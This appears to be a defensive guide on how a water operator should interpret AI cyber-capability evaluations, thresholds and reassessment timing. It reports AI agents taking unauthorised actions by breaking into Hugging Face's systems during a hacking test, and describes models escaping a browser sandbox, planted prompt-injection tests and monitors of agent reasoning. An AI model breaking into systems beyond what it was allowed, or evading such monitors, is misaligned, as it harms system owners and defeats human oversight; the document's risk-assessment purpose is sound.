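GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 out of 12 runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. If its chance of success in any one run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². If *p* were 70%, that chance would be only about 1.4%, so 70% is hard to believe. If *p* were 90%, it would be 28%, so the result is consistent with a 90% success rate.

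A common convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The smallest value not rejected solves *p*¹² = 0.05, so it is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. Statisticians call this the one-sided 95% lower bound. The runs therefore support the claim that the model solves this range at least about 78% of the time, but they aren't enough to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that fails 10% of the time.

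For GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs, the same calculation gives a bound of 76%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure lowers the bound to 66%. Excluding that run is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but there is so little data that this one run changes the bound by ten percentage points.

The formula also works for failures. If a model fails all *n* runs, its highest plausible success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 22% for 12 runs and 45% for 5. An assessor who reads that GPT-5.6 Sol "failed every attempt" should therefore check how many attempts it had before concluding that it could not do the task.

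Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 between versions. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because the earlier version never completed it. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy is much too wide to be explained by chance, unless Sol had only one or two runs.

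These calculations don't extend beyond the range. The 78% applies only to repeated attempts on one network with the safeguards off and no defenders. Marlbeck's regulator would rather know what share of well-designed networks the model could take over, and AISI has a sample of one. With *n* = 1, the same formula gives a lower bound of 5%, and even that assumes the network was picked at random. Single runs on twelve different networks would improve this estimate a lot, unlike twelve more runs on Zero Energy, but the networks would be expensive to build at five months each.

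### Irregular's trials on real products

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers some of what a single range leaves out. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests, so they are less independent than AISI's, but they include many more targets.

The main suite, FrontierCyber, tests models on software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Testers give the model an objective and can verify whether it succeeds, but they don't plant a flaw or set a route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

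| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The results don't follow the order of difficulty that people predicted. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. How hard a task seems to people is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. An assessor should therefore be wary of concluding that a model can't do a hard task because it failed a medium one. Similarly, the scores in the last row might not stay at zero for long, even though experts consider those targets very hard.

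During the trials, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws. One let it take over the server process of a widely used open-source database. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third gave it control inside a common browser, but the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies and people who maintain the software and has withheld the details.

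Irregular also ran shorter exercises. GPT-6 Astra's average success was 100% in network attack simulation and 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 94% and 85% for Sol. It showed no real improvement in evasion, which means avoiding detection, scoring 52% against Sol's 51%. This result bears directly on Zero Energy, where AISI could not test evasion because nobody was watching. It also fits NCSC's view that defenders who monitor their own systems keep an advantage. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 22 exercises and GPT-6.2 Astra was not part of the comparison.

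AISI and Irregular seem to disagree about whether the models can break into hardened targets. AISI concluded that the Astra models can attack a hardened target from start to finish, while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". SecurityWeek reports that, in OpenAI's own testing, the model gained the highest level of access on a hardened operating system. The most likely explanation is that "hardened" means something different in each case. AISI hardened a network, where one mistake in how the parts fit together may be enough to let an intruder through. Irregular's most difficult targets are presumably ones whose makers have spent years removing flaws. Marlbeck's network is much more like AISI's network than Irregular's targets, and is probably weaker than both.

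### AgentCyberRange and the value of a hint

Outsiders cannot repeat AISI's or Irregular's tests, since neither publishes its ranges in full. In June 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released an open alternative, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. It has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, plus 8 simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks have defences that react, such as antivirus software and honeypots (decoy machines that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them).

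The team tested six AI systems with the same prompts and budgets. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks, in which the attacker tries to get in from outside, and 31.7% of the tasks that start from a foothold inside a network. The systems missed hidden entry points, set off honeypots, left warning signs and often gave different results when they repeated a task. They also found flaws the team had not included, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

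GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones and AgentCyberRange are close, at 30% and 31.7%, but they aren't comparable because they measure different things. The 30% is the share of runs in which the model completed an entire attack (3 out of 10). The 31.7% is the share of separate tasks it completed, which it could have done without ever taking over a whole network.

For an assessor, the most useful part of the design is the three levels of information it gives the model. At the lowest level, the model gets only an address to attack. At the highest, it also gets the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each for web tasks, and a network map and specific known vulnerabilities for network tasks. With more information, GPT-5.5's scores rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks.

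A hint in a test represents information that a real attacker could buy, steal or already know. If a former employee sells a gang Marlbeck's network diagram, the gang's model moves up from the bottom level even though the model itself hasn't changed. The results also give a rough idea of what a knowledgeable human partner might add, which tests of the model alone don't measure. They suggest that keeping its diagrams confidential helps Marlbeck only modestly, since the model still solved nearly a third of the internal tasks without a map.

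### Why scores move when the model stays the same

Testers limit how much a model may read and write in one run, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). This limit matters more for newer models. The Decoder reports that on The Last Ones, older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest keep improving sharply beyond a million tokens. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, and its performance was still rising when it reached the limit, so the April result depended partly on the limit AISI chose.

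Any failure should be interpreted in light of the test's budget. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A state determined to get into a particular network can keep spending after a tester's fixed budget would have run out.

Tools also affect the score. The models that attempted The Last Ones had standard security testing programs and some extra software for the task. They could also condense their earlier work, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, so that a long run could continue after the model had filled its working memory. Otherwise, a model might lose track of what it had found in the first hour. Liu and colleagues list their results by system, meaning a model together with the software that runs it, which is more accurate than listing them by model alone. A company that assumes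 attackers will use the plain model may underestimate what it can do with better software.

Safeguards limit what a user can get from a model without changing what it can do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the 8.5% it did not refuse by the range results would not give an attacker's chance of success, because a whole attack involves many requests, some of which look innocent, and one refusal may end the attack or only make the attacker rephrase. To find out what the public version can do on Zero Energy, AISI would have to run the range again with the safeguards on.

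### When a test gets too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. AISI's set of separate cyber tasks had almost reached that point by May. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on even its longest tasks, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security reported that without the limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate how long a task the models could handle.

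ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. On a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have seen public descriptions of the older ones during training, in which case the perfect score partly reflects memory.

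Marlbeck can use both numbers. The 39% is the better guide to the days just after a supplier announces a flaw, when the company is still testing the fix. The 100% matters for the old pump-control server, which nobody has updated for years. An assessor should now assume that an attacker with a good model can exploit any well-documented flaw on it.

Testers usually respond to saturation by building a harder test, as AISI did with Zero Energy. It was meant to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used. Time and cost remain informative after the success rate stops changing. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, but the newer model took 64% less time and cost 61% less.

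A test that stops at 100% cannot measure further gains in capability. If the next model also solves Zero Energy every time, it could be ten times as capable and still get the same result. An assessor could mistake this saturated result for stability, and a regulator might then conclude that the threat is unchanged and leave Marlbeck's targets as they are. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

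### What an assessor needs from a result

Some sceptics doubt that these scores matter much. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, cites their argument that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a good reason not to predict the number of attacks from a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about whether Marlbeck's defences would hold, since attackers may not have tried yet.

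To use a result, the assessor has to know the conditions of the test and compare each of them with the organisation under assessment.

| What to record | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | What is different at Marlbeck |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Pre-release version, safeguards off, no internet, no human help | An attacker has to get round the safeguards or find a model without them, but can use the internet and step in when the model gets stuck |
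| Cost | Median of $168 for the model | The attacker also pays for servers and for someone to set up the attack |
| Time | Median of 15.4 hours | A bank holiday weekend gives an attacker about 72 hours with one engineer on call |
| Access | Some internal systems, no login details | Attackers may start outside, or inside with a valid password |
| Defences present | A design that experts had reviewed, automated controls, nobody responding | Older equipment and a less thorough design, but staff who respond in working hours |

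Some differences favour Marlbeck and others favour the attacker, and there is no formula for adding them up. Writing them down at least stops an assessor from treating "solved the hardest range" as though it meant "could shut off the water". It also shows which further test would be most useful. For Marlbeck, that would be a range with pump controllers and a small security team that doesn't work at night.

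The record can also expose a weak threat assumption. Marlbeck's assessors assumed an attacker would spend up to £20,000 and 50 hours of a model's running time. GPT-6.2 Astra can complete three median-length solves of Zero Energy in 50 hours for about $500 in total, so the money limit hardly restrains the attacker's use of the model. The 50-hour limit also needs care, because an attacker can run several copies at once. AISI evidently did so when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, since 12 median-length runs would not fit into four days one after another. The assessors would do better to state how many separate attempts Marlbeck should withstand in a single weekend.

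## Validity over time: when a new release makes an assessment out of date

Assessors choose the number of attempts with the models available at the time in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came out in July 2026. By the end of November, AISI had tested two newer models that could solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which Sol had never solved. An assessor who had treated Sol as the limit of what models can do would have been wrong by then.

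### The CAF's rule on reassessment

NCSC deals with this mainly under the outcome on risk management (A2.a), where each column sets a different standard:

- **Not achieved:** risk assessments are a "one-off" activity, or the organisation doesn't do them at all.
- **Partially achieved:** the organisation assesses risk "when significant events potentially affect the essential function(s)". The examples are replacing a system, introducing new or emergent technologies, and a change in the cyber security threat.
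- **Achieved:** risk assessments are "dynamic and readily updated in the light of relevant changes". These may include technical changes to systems, a change of use, new or emergent technologies, and new threat information.

For an amber rating, Marlbeck can wait to update its assessment until the threat has changed and someone has judged the change significant. For green, new information about the threat is enough to require an update. AISI's December results are new information, even if no attacker has yet tried to use either model against a water company. The green wording also implies speed, since an assessment that takes six months to redo would be hard to describe as "readily updated".

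Other outcomes follow a similar pattern. For security policies (B1.a), an amber rating requires a review after major incidents, and a green rating also requires one after any change in the threat. For assurance (A2.c), a green rating requires Marlbeck to check that its defences "remain effective for the lifetime over which they are needed". One red indicator for the same outcome is assuming that all is well "because there have been no known problems to date". Marlbeck's managers would be doing this if they still trusted the March report in June only because nobody had broken in.

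These rules apply to Marlbeck's own risk assessments. They don't set an expiry date for the 41 ratings. Marlbeck could update its risk assessment every month and earn a green rating for A2.a while the regulator kept using ratings from March for everything else.

### NCSC's statement of 1 December 2026

According to KBY Technologies, NCSC said in a post by Peter Haigh on its website on 1 December that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date, and that organisations may need to review risks they had accepted as manageable. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, from the security company fromIT, gives the same cut-off. It adds that none of NCSC's advice is new, but that the agency wants organisations to act on it faster. For example, NCSC now asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

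NCSC thinks the latest models could possibly, perhaps even probably, break into some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the CAF. Meeting the CAF therefore still gives some protection, and NCSC did not say that every old verdict was wrong. It also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, though this helps only if someone responds in time.

A cut-off at the end of 2025 is easy to apply but rough. Marlbeck's assessors visited in March 2026, so their report would count as current. But no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's easier network, before April, so the assessors' knowledge of attackers was much closer to the evidence available in December 2025 than to that available in December 2026. It would be safer to judge a report by the models its assessors considered than by the year they wrote it.

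The parts of a risk analysis also go out of date at different speeds. Marlbeck's estimate of what happens to a hospital after six hours without water is probably as good as it was in 2025, but its estimate of how soon an attacker could exploit a new flaw in the gateway probably isn't. Reviewers who start with the likelihood of an attack and leave the consequences until later will find most of the outdated estimates.

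### How fast a threat assumption ages

AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%, measured by the time a human expert would need. It then estimates how long this length takes to double, which gives a rough idea of how fast models are improving.

In an April open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*, UK ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that "capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They were citing AISI, whose published estimates are specifically of task length. In February, AISI estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months, as Help Net Security reported, down from eight months the previous November. METR, a non-profit research group, found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering.

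If the length of the tasks a model can do doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. With *d* = 4, it grows by a factor of 2³ = 8 in one year and 2⁶ = 64 in two. If a model could do one hour of an expert's work when it was assessed, its successor would be able to do eight hours (a full working day) a year later, and 64 hours (eight working days) the year after that.

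A regulator can also choose the reassessment interval based on how much growth it will accept between assessments. To limit growth to at most a factor of *k*, it needs 2^(*T*/*d*) ≤ *k*, which means reassessing at least every *d* · log₂(*k*) months.

| Doubling time (*d*) | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Interval for *k* = 2 | Interval for *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4 months | 8 months |
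| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 8 months | 16 months |

Increasing the doubling time *d* from 4 to 4.7 months nearly halves the growth over two years, but it delays a four-month reassessment by only three weeks. A regulator that reassesses often can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about *d*.

The regulator can't use the formula to choose *k*, which is in effect the safety margin in the last verdict. If Marlbeck's assessors had good reason to think that its defences would also hold against models able to do tasks four times as long, the verdict should last about eight months. If they concluded that the defences were only just good enough, *k* is 1 and log₂(1) = 0, so the verdict was due for review as soon as they signed it. Assessors seldom record a margin, and A2.a doesn't require them to.

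Task length is also a poor measure of risk, because doubling it doesn't double the chance that Marlbeck loses its water supply. If the easiest route to the pumps would take an expert 20 hours, an increase from one hour to two makes little difference, but an increase from 15 hours to 30 brings the whole route within reach. The number of attacks also depends on who wants to attack. AISI says the estimates don't show when models will reach a particular level of ability or how they would perform against a defended company network.

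The estimate becomes less reliable as models improve. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, testers need tasks on which it succeeds less often. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had nearly saturated AISI's tasks by May, so their true figures are beyond what those tasks can measure. Both were well above the earlier trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. If growth is now faster, every interval in the table is too long. The four-month figure is a good reason to doubt a yearly assessment cycle, but it is too uncertain to base a schedule on.

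### Four dates for one capability

A regulator that wants to time a reassessment also has to decide when a capability "arrives", because different people get it at different times.

| Date | Who can use the capability | What it means for Marlbeck |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds the model | The developer's staff and perhaps government testers | A theft or a runaway agent could already cause harm, but outsiders may not know that the model exists |
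| Vetted users get access | Selected security companies and software makers | More flaws get fixed, so Marlbeck has more patches to install |
| The model goes on general sale | Anyone with an account, within the developer's safeguards | An attacker who can get round the safeguards has the capability |
| A downloadable model matches it | Anyone with suitable computers | An attacker can remove the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model |

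The dates of testing, release and publication can be close together. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI ran its tests between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI had released the model, which was out by the end of the month. AISI published its results on 1 December, so operators learned what the model could do only after its release. Access for vetted users can start before a general release or run alongside it. Kendall and Jarvis mention one such scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI was expanding in April.

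Marlbeck's threat assumption covers any model that is on general sale or free to download, so two of these dates should prompt a review. The first is the model's general release, when the assessor has to judge how well its safeguards would hold. The second is the date a downloadable model matches its capabilities, after which that judgement no longer matters.

### What Kimi K3 suggests about the last delay

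Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, can be used to estimate how long downloadable models take to match the best closed ones. Moonshot released it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed confirms that it later did so, under a custom licence. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

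Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, had averaged 22. By this measure, Kimi K3 slightly outperformed February's best model five to six months later.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in 1 of its 10 attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model of any kind to do so, in April, which suggests a lag of only three to four months, though one success in ten is weak evidence that Kimi K3 has matched Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's true success rate could be as low as 0.5%, because a model with that rate would still succeed at least once in ten attempts about 5% of the time, the conventional cutoff for small samples.

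Kimi K3 had not caught up at all on writing exploits. ExploitBench has 41 tasks built on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker makes the target run any program they like. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. So the delay depends on which ability the attacker needs. A gang that buys a working exploit and needs help only once it is inside Marlbeck's network may have had to wait less than six months, while one that wants the model to write the exploit was still waiting in July.

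Estimates based on other models fall in a similar range:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from July 2026, found that the best downloadable models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index compiled by Epoch AI and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3.
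- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi K3's successor, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model from June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which makes the delay about five months.

In July AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that downloadable models have followed those jumps with roughly the usual lag. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network.

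If the delay stays at 4 to 7 months, a downloadable model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. NCSC thinks comparable capability will probably reach such models sometime in 2027. Marlbeck can use March as a planning date. From then on, its assessors should give no weight to developers' safeguards when judging whether the network would survive an intruder who is already inside.

Price may matter as well. AISI calculated that a full-length run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on The Last Ones, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

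### What should start a reassessment

NCSC leaves open what exactly should count as a "relevant change". An operator or regulator could use any of four triggers.

| Trigger | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, such as every March | Easy to budget for, but wasted in a quiet year | A model that comes out in April goes unexamined for 11 months |
| Each major release | High, because releases are frequent | Improvements that need no new model, such as better software around an old one |
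| Capability threshold | Low for the operator, because somebody else runs the tests | Growth below the threshold, and abilities that nobody tests |
| Incident | Nothing until it happens, then a rushed and expensive review | Every attack before the first one that somebody notices |

A full reassessment after every release would be impractical. Between April and November 2026, developers released at least nine models that testers compared on cyber tasks, which is more than one a month. If a full assessment takes 60 staff days, Marlbeck would have spent at least 540 staff days assessing them, leaving its security team less time to disconnect the gateway or replace the old pump-control server.

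Assessors who watch only for new releases will also miss improvements to older models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve on AISI's results.

A capability threshold, which a developer or government sets in advance, should produce fewer false alarms. But Marlbeck has to rely on somebody else to choose the right ability, test for it and publish the result promptly. For example, a model could make a skilled criminal three times as fast without reaching a threshold that requires it to carry out a complete attack on its own.

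An incident is the worst choice as the only trigger for reassessment, because reassessing after an attack doesn't help the first victim. Relying on incidents alone also comes close to the red indicator about assuming that all is well when there have been no known problems. Incidents are still essential as an additional trigger, because a real attack can reveal weaknesses that no test has covered.

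A short check before any full reassessment avoids most of the work. After each major release, someone compares the published test results with the written threat assumption to see whether any line is now false. Often none will be, and the check can end with a dated note. If a new model cuts the time to build an exploit from 12 hours to 6, the assessor revisits the ratings that relied on the 12-hour figure, such as vulnerability management, but not unrelated ones such as staff training. Nine one-day checks and two partial reassessments of ten days each would take 29 days instead of 540.

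The regulator could do the short check once for all the water companies it oversees, because they face much the same models. Each company would then assess only how the change affects its own systems. A yearly assessment would still be worth keeping to catch small changes that nobody thought important enough to report.

### When the hosted model changes and the contract does not

A new release can also change Marlbeck's own systems, as it did in June when the assistant's supplier switched models under the same contract. An update by the model's developer can be even harder to notice, because the supplier doesn't have to do anything.

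For an amber rating on secure software (A4.b), the CAF requires an arrangement for the supplier to tell Marlbeck about significant events that could harm Marlbeck's systems. The wording doesn't mention a change of model, which a supplier might regard as a routine improvement. Marlbeck's contract should therefore list model changes as significant events and set a notice period for them.

One remedy is version pinning, in which the supplier asks the developer for a specific dated version of the model and uses it until both the supplier and Marlbeck are ready to change. Marlbeck can then test the new version before the switch, as it would test a patch for its pumps.

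Pinning only postpones the change, because developers eventually retire old versions. It may fix the weights, but the developer can still adjust the safeguards and the supplier can still rewrite the system instructions. It can also leave Marlbeck less safe than upgrading would, if the new version is better at ignoring instructions hidden in contractors' reports. Marlbeck could keep using a downloadable model after its developer retired it, which AISI counts among the benefits of such models, but Marlbeck would then have to maintain it.

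Repeat tests can reveal changes that nobody announced. Marlbeck could keep a fixed set of 200 test reports, each with a harmless hidden instruction, and run them through the assistant every week. Suppose the assistant obeyed 2 of the instructions in March and 9 in June. If its behaviour had not changed, each of those 11 failures would have been equally likely to fall in either month, and the chance of at least 9 falling in June would be (55 + 11 + 1)/2¹¹, or about 3%. Something has probably changed, and Marlbeck should restrict the assistant until it finds out what. Weekly testing will produce an occasional false alarm at this level, so a company should repeat a suspicious result before calling the supplier.

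A steady score is weaker evidence, because the model may have changed in some way the 200 reports don't test, or attackers may have found a new kind of hidden instruction. Marlbeck should add new examples as they become known, but keep the old ones so it can compare results over time.

The tool permissions need a different test, which checks that every attempt at a forbidden action fails. Attempts should fail whichever model the assistant uses, because ordinary software enforces the permissions. If they always do, the part of the verdict that relies on the permissions can remain valid after a change of model, but the part that relies on the model's behavior has to be tested again.

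### Advance notice

Repeat tests detect a change only after it has happened. With advance notice, Marlbeck could prepare for a more capable model before attackers obtained one.

Governments sometimes get advance notice of a release, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in 30 days. This average growth is small, but a single release can bring a much larger jump, and the notice would be for those releases.

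A government's early access to a model helps Marlbeck only if someone passes on a warning. Officials may hesitate, because a leak could damage the developer's business or reveal to criminals which product to wait for. But they could warn Marlbeck without naming the model or describing any flaw. It would be enough to say that, from a certain date, Marlbeck should assume attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within six hours. Its assessors could then put that number into the threat assumption.

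Software makers with early access can look for flaws in their own products before attackers do. NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Martin reported that the Linux project, whose operating system runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Marlbeck benefits from these fixes only after installing them, and until then they can also help attackers by making the flaws public. If software makers get early access but operators get no extra time or staff, operators could end up with a longer list of publicly known flaws they have not yet fixed.

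Every operator gets a longer warning in the 4 to 7 months before a downloadable model catches up. AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. In 30 days, Marlbeck could take the gateway off the open internet and practise working without it. NCSC's advice of 1 December starts with such internet-facing systems, and says organisations should replace or remove any they can't scan, patch or monitor. Dividing the control-room network into separate zones would take more of the 4 to 7 months and require funding. If Marlbeck's board approves spending only in April each year, a plan that begins with GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November could still be waiting for funds when the first downloadable equivalent appears.

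## Evidence from model developers: thresholds, safety cases and limits on access

Marlbeck's board could have started planning before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It released the model 27 days later. The announcement was public, so a water company had nearly as much notice as the US framework of June 2026 would give the government.

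A warning like this has to come from the developer, which has access to the model before anyone else and can see what its customers ask the model to do. To use a developer's evidence, Marlbeck's assessors need to know what the developer's labels mean and how far to trust them.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protections. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for cyber security. A model reaches a threshold by meeting either of that threshold's two conditions. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists OpenAI's thresholds alongside those of other developers.

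| Level | Condition on software flaws | Condition on whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Automates attacks from start to finish on "reasonably hardened" targets |
| Critical | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits, with tools but no human help | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |

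OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. The definitions rely heavily on the word "hardened" but give no way to measure it. Marlbeck's network, with its old pump-control server, is at best "reasonably hardened", so a High model should already worry its managers.

### The first Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, the model had escaped from a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer. This result is more worrying than Irregular's, which came from testing the same model against a browser with the sandbox turned off.

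OpenAI requires protection against both misuse of a Critical model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. AI agents had recently taken such actions during one of the company's hacking tests, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back its larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them only on 28 August.

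| Where the protection applies | What OpenAI did | What Marlbeck might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Isolated the test environments, restricted network access, strengthened the encryption of the weights and monitored every use of Astra as an agent | Nothing directly, though theft and runaway agents become less likely |
| All users | Trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automatic checks, and set stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk | Refusals of some legitimate security questions |
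| Agents | Added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised | An assistant that stops halfway through a job |
| Advanced cyber work | Opened it to a small group of testers, with approved defenders to follow | No access without approval |

OpenAI warned that the monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security and long-running agents. In ChatGPT, the system may ask the user to review the action and continue. Marlbeck's supplier uses the model through a programming interface, where the task stops instead. The company therefore needs a way to notice half-finished work orders, which it might not have needed with a less capable model.

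The delay presumably cost OpenAI money, so it is some evidence that a threshold can change what a developer does. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran many of the tests, and decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. It promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing the model's capabilities, which gives outsiders a partial check on the rating.

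### What developers agree on

The Frontier Model Forum's report lists the cyber thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most define a threshold by what a model can do. Capability is a compromise between computing power, which is easier to measure but doesn't always make a model more dangerous, and risk, which is more direct but which nobody can estimate reliably.

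The members broadly agree on two dangers. A model might give someone with little expertise enough help to carry out a sophisticated attack, or it might carry out a whole attack on its own. Nearly all members also treat discovering zero-days as a major step up in capability.

The developers agree much less on where to set their thresholds. Amazon's threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Meta's is based on an outcome, the automated takeover of a fully patched, company-sized network with multi-factor authentication. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it gives a low-skilled attacker "meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. A model could do that and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. An assessor therefore can't compare two developers' models by the names of their ratings.

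The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that developers have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or state-of-the-art security, or on how much evidence is needed to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. The frameworks generally contain little about help for skilled, well-resourced groups, although a model could double the number of companies a state group can attack at once without helping novices. This gap matters to Marlbeck because states account for most attacks on UK infrastructure.

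### The 2024 argument from inability

A threshold rating doesn't show why releasing a model is acceptable. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), adapted the method to the risk of AI-enabled hacking.

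Their template is for an inability argument, which holds that a model couldn't do serious harm even with no safeguards at all. They chose it because it was the simplest argument available, and because developers at the time mostly relied on it, whether they said so or not. It has four steps:

1. **Claim.** Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk models.** The developer describes ways the claim could be false, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
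3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer can't let the model loose on a real water company, so it substitutes challenges like those in hacking competitions. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well a cyber security apprentice would do.
4. **Evaluation results.** The developer shows that the non-expert with the model still falls short of the apprentice. It must also show that the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance.

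Goemans and colleagues attached "defeaters" to the steps, meaning reasons the argument might fail. For example, a developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model does badly, or a state may have private data on software flaws and use it to train the model further than the testers could.

New kinds of attack need separate treatment, because nobody can design a test for an attack they haven't thought of. The developer has to show that it monitors for such attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues warned that taking a model offline would not work once people had downloaded the model.

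By 2026 the argument had failed at step 4 for the most capable models, which could complete most of AISI's expert-level competition challenges and, later, its hardest simulated network. The claim, the risk models and the choice of tasks might still be sound, but the results no longer support the claim. Substituting harder tasks does not fix the argument, because step 2 depends on the model failing the easy ones.

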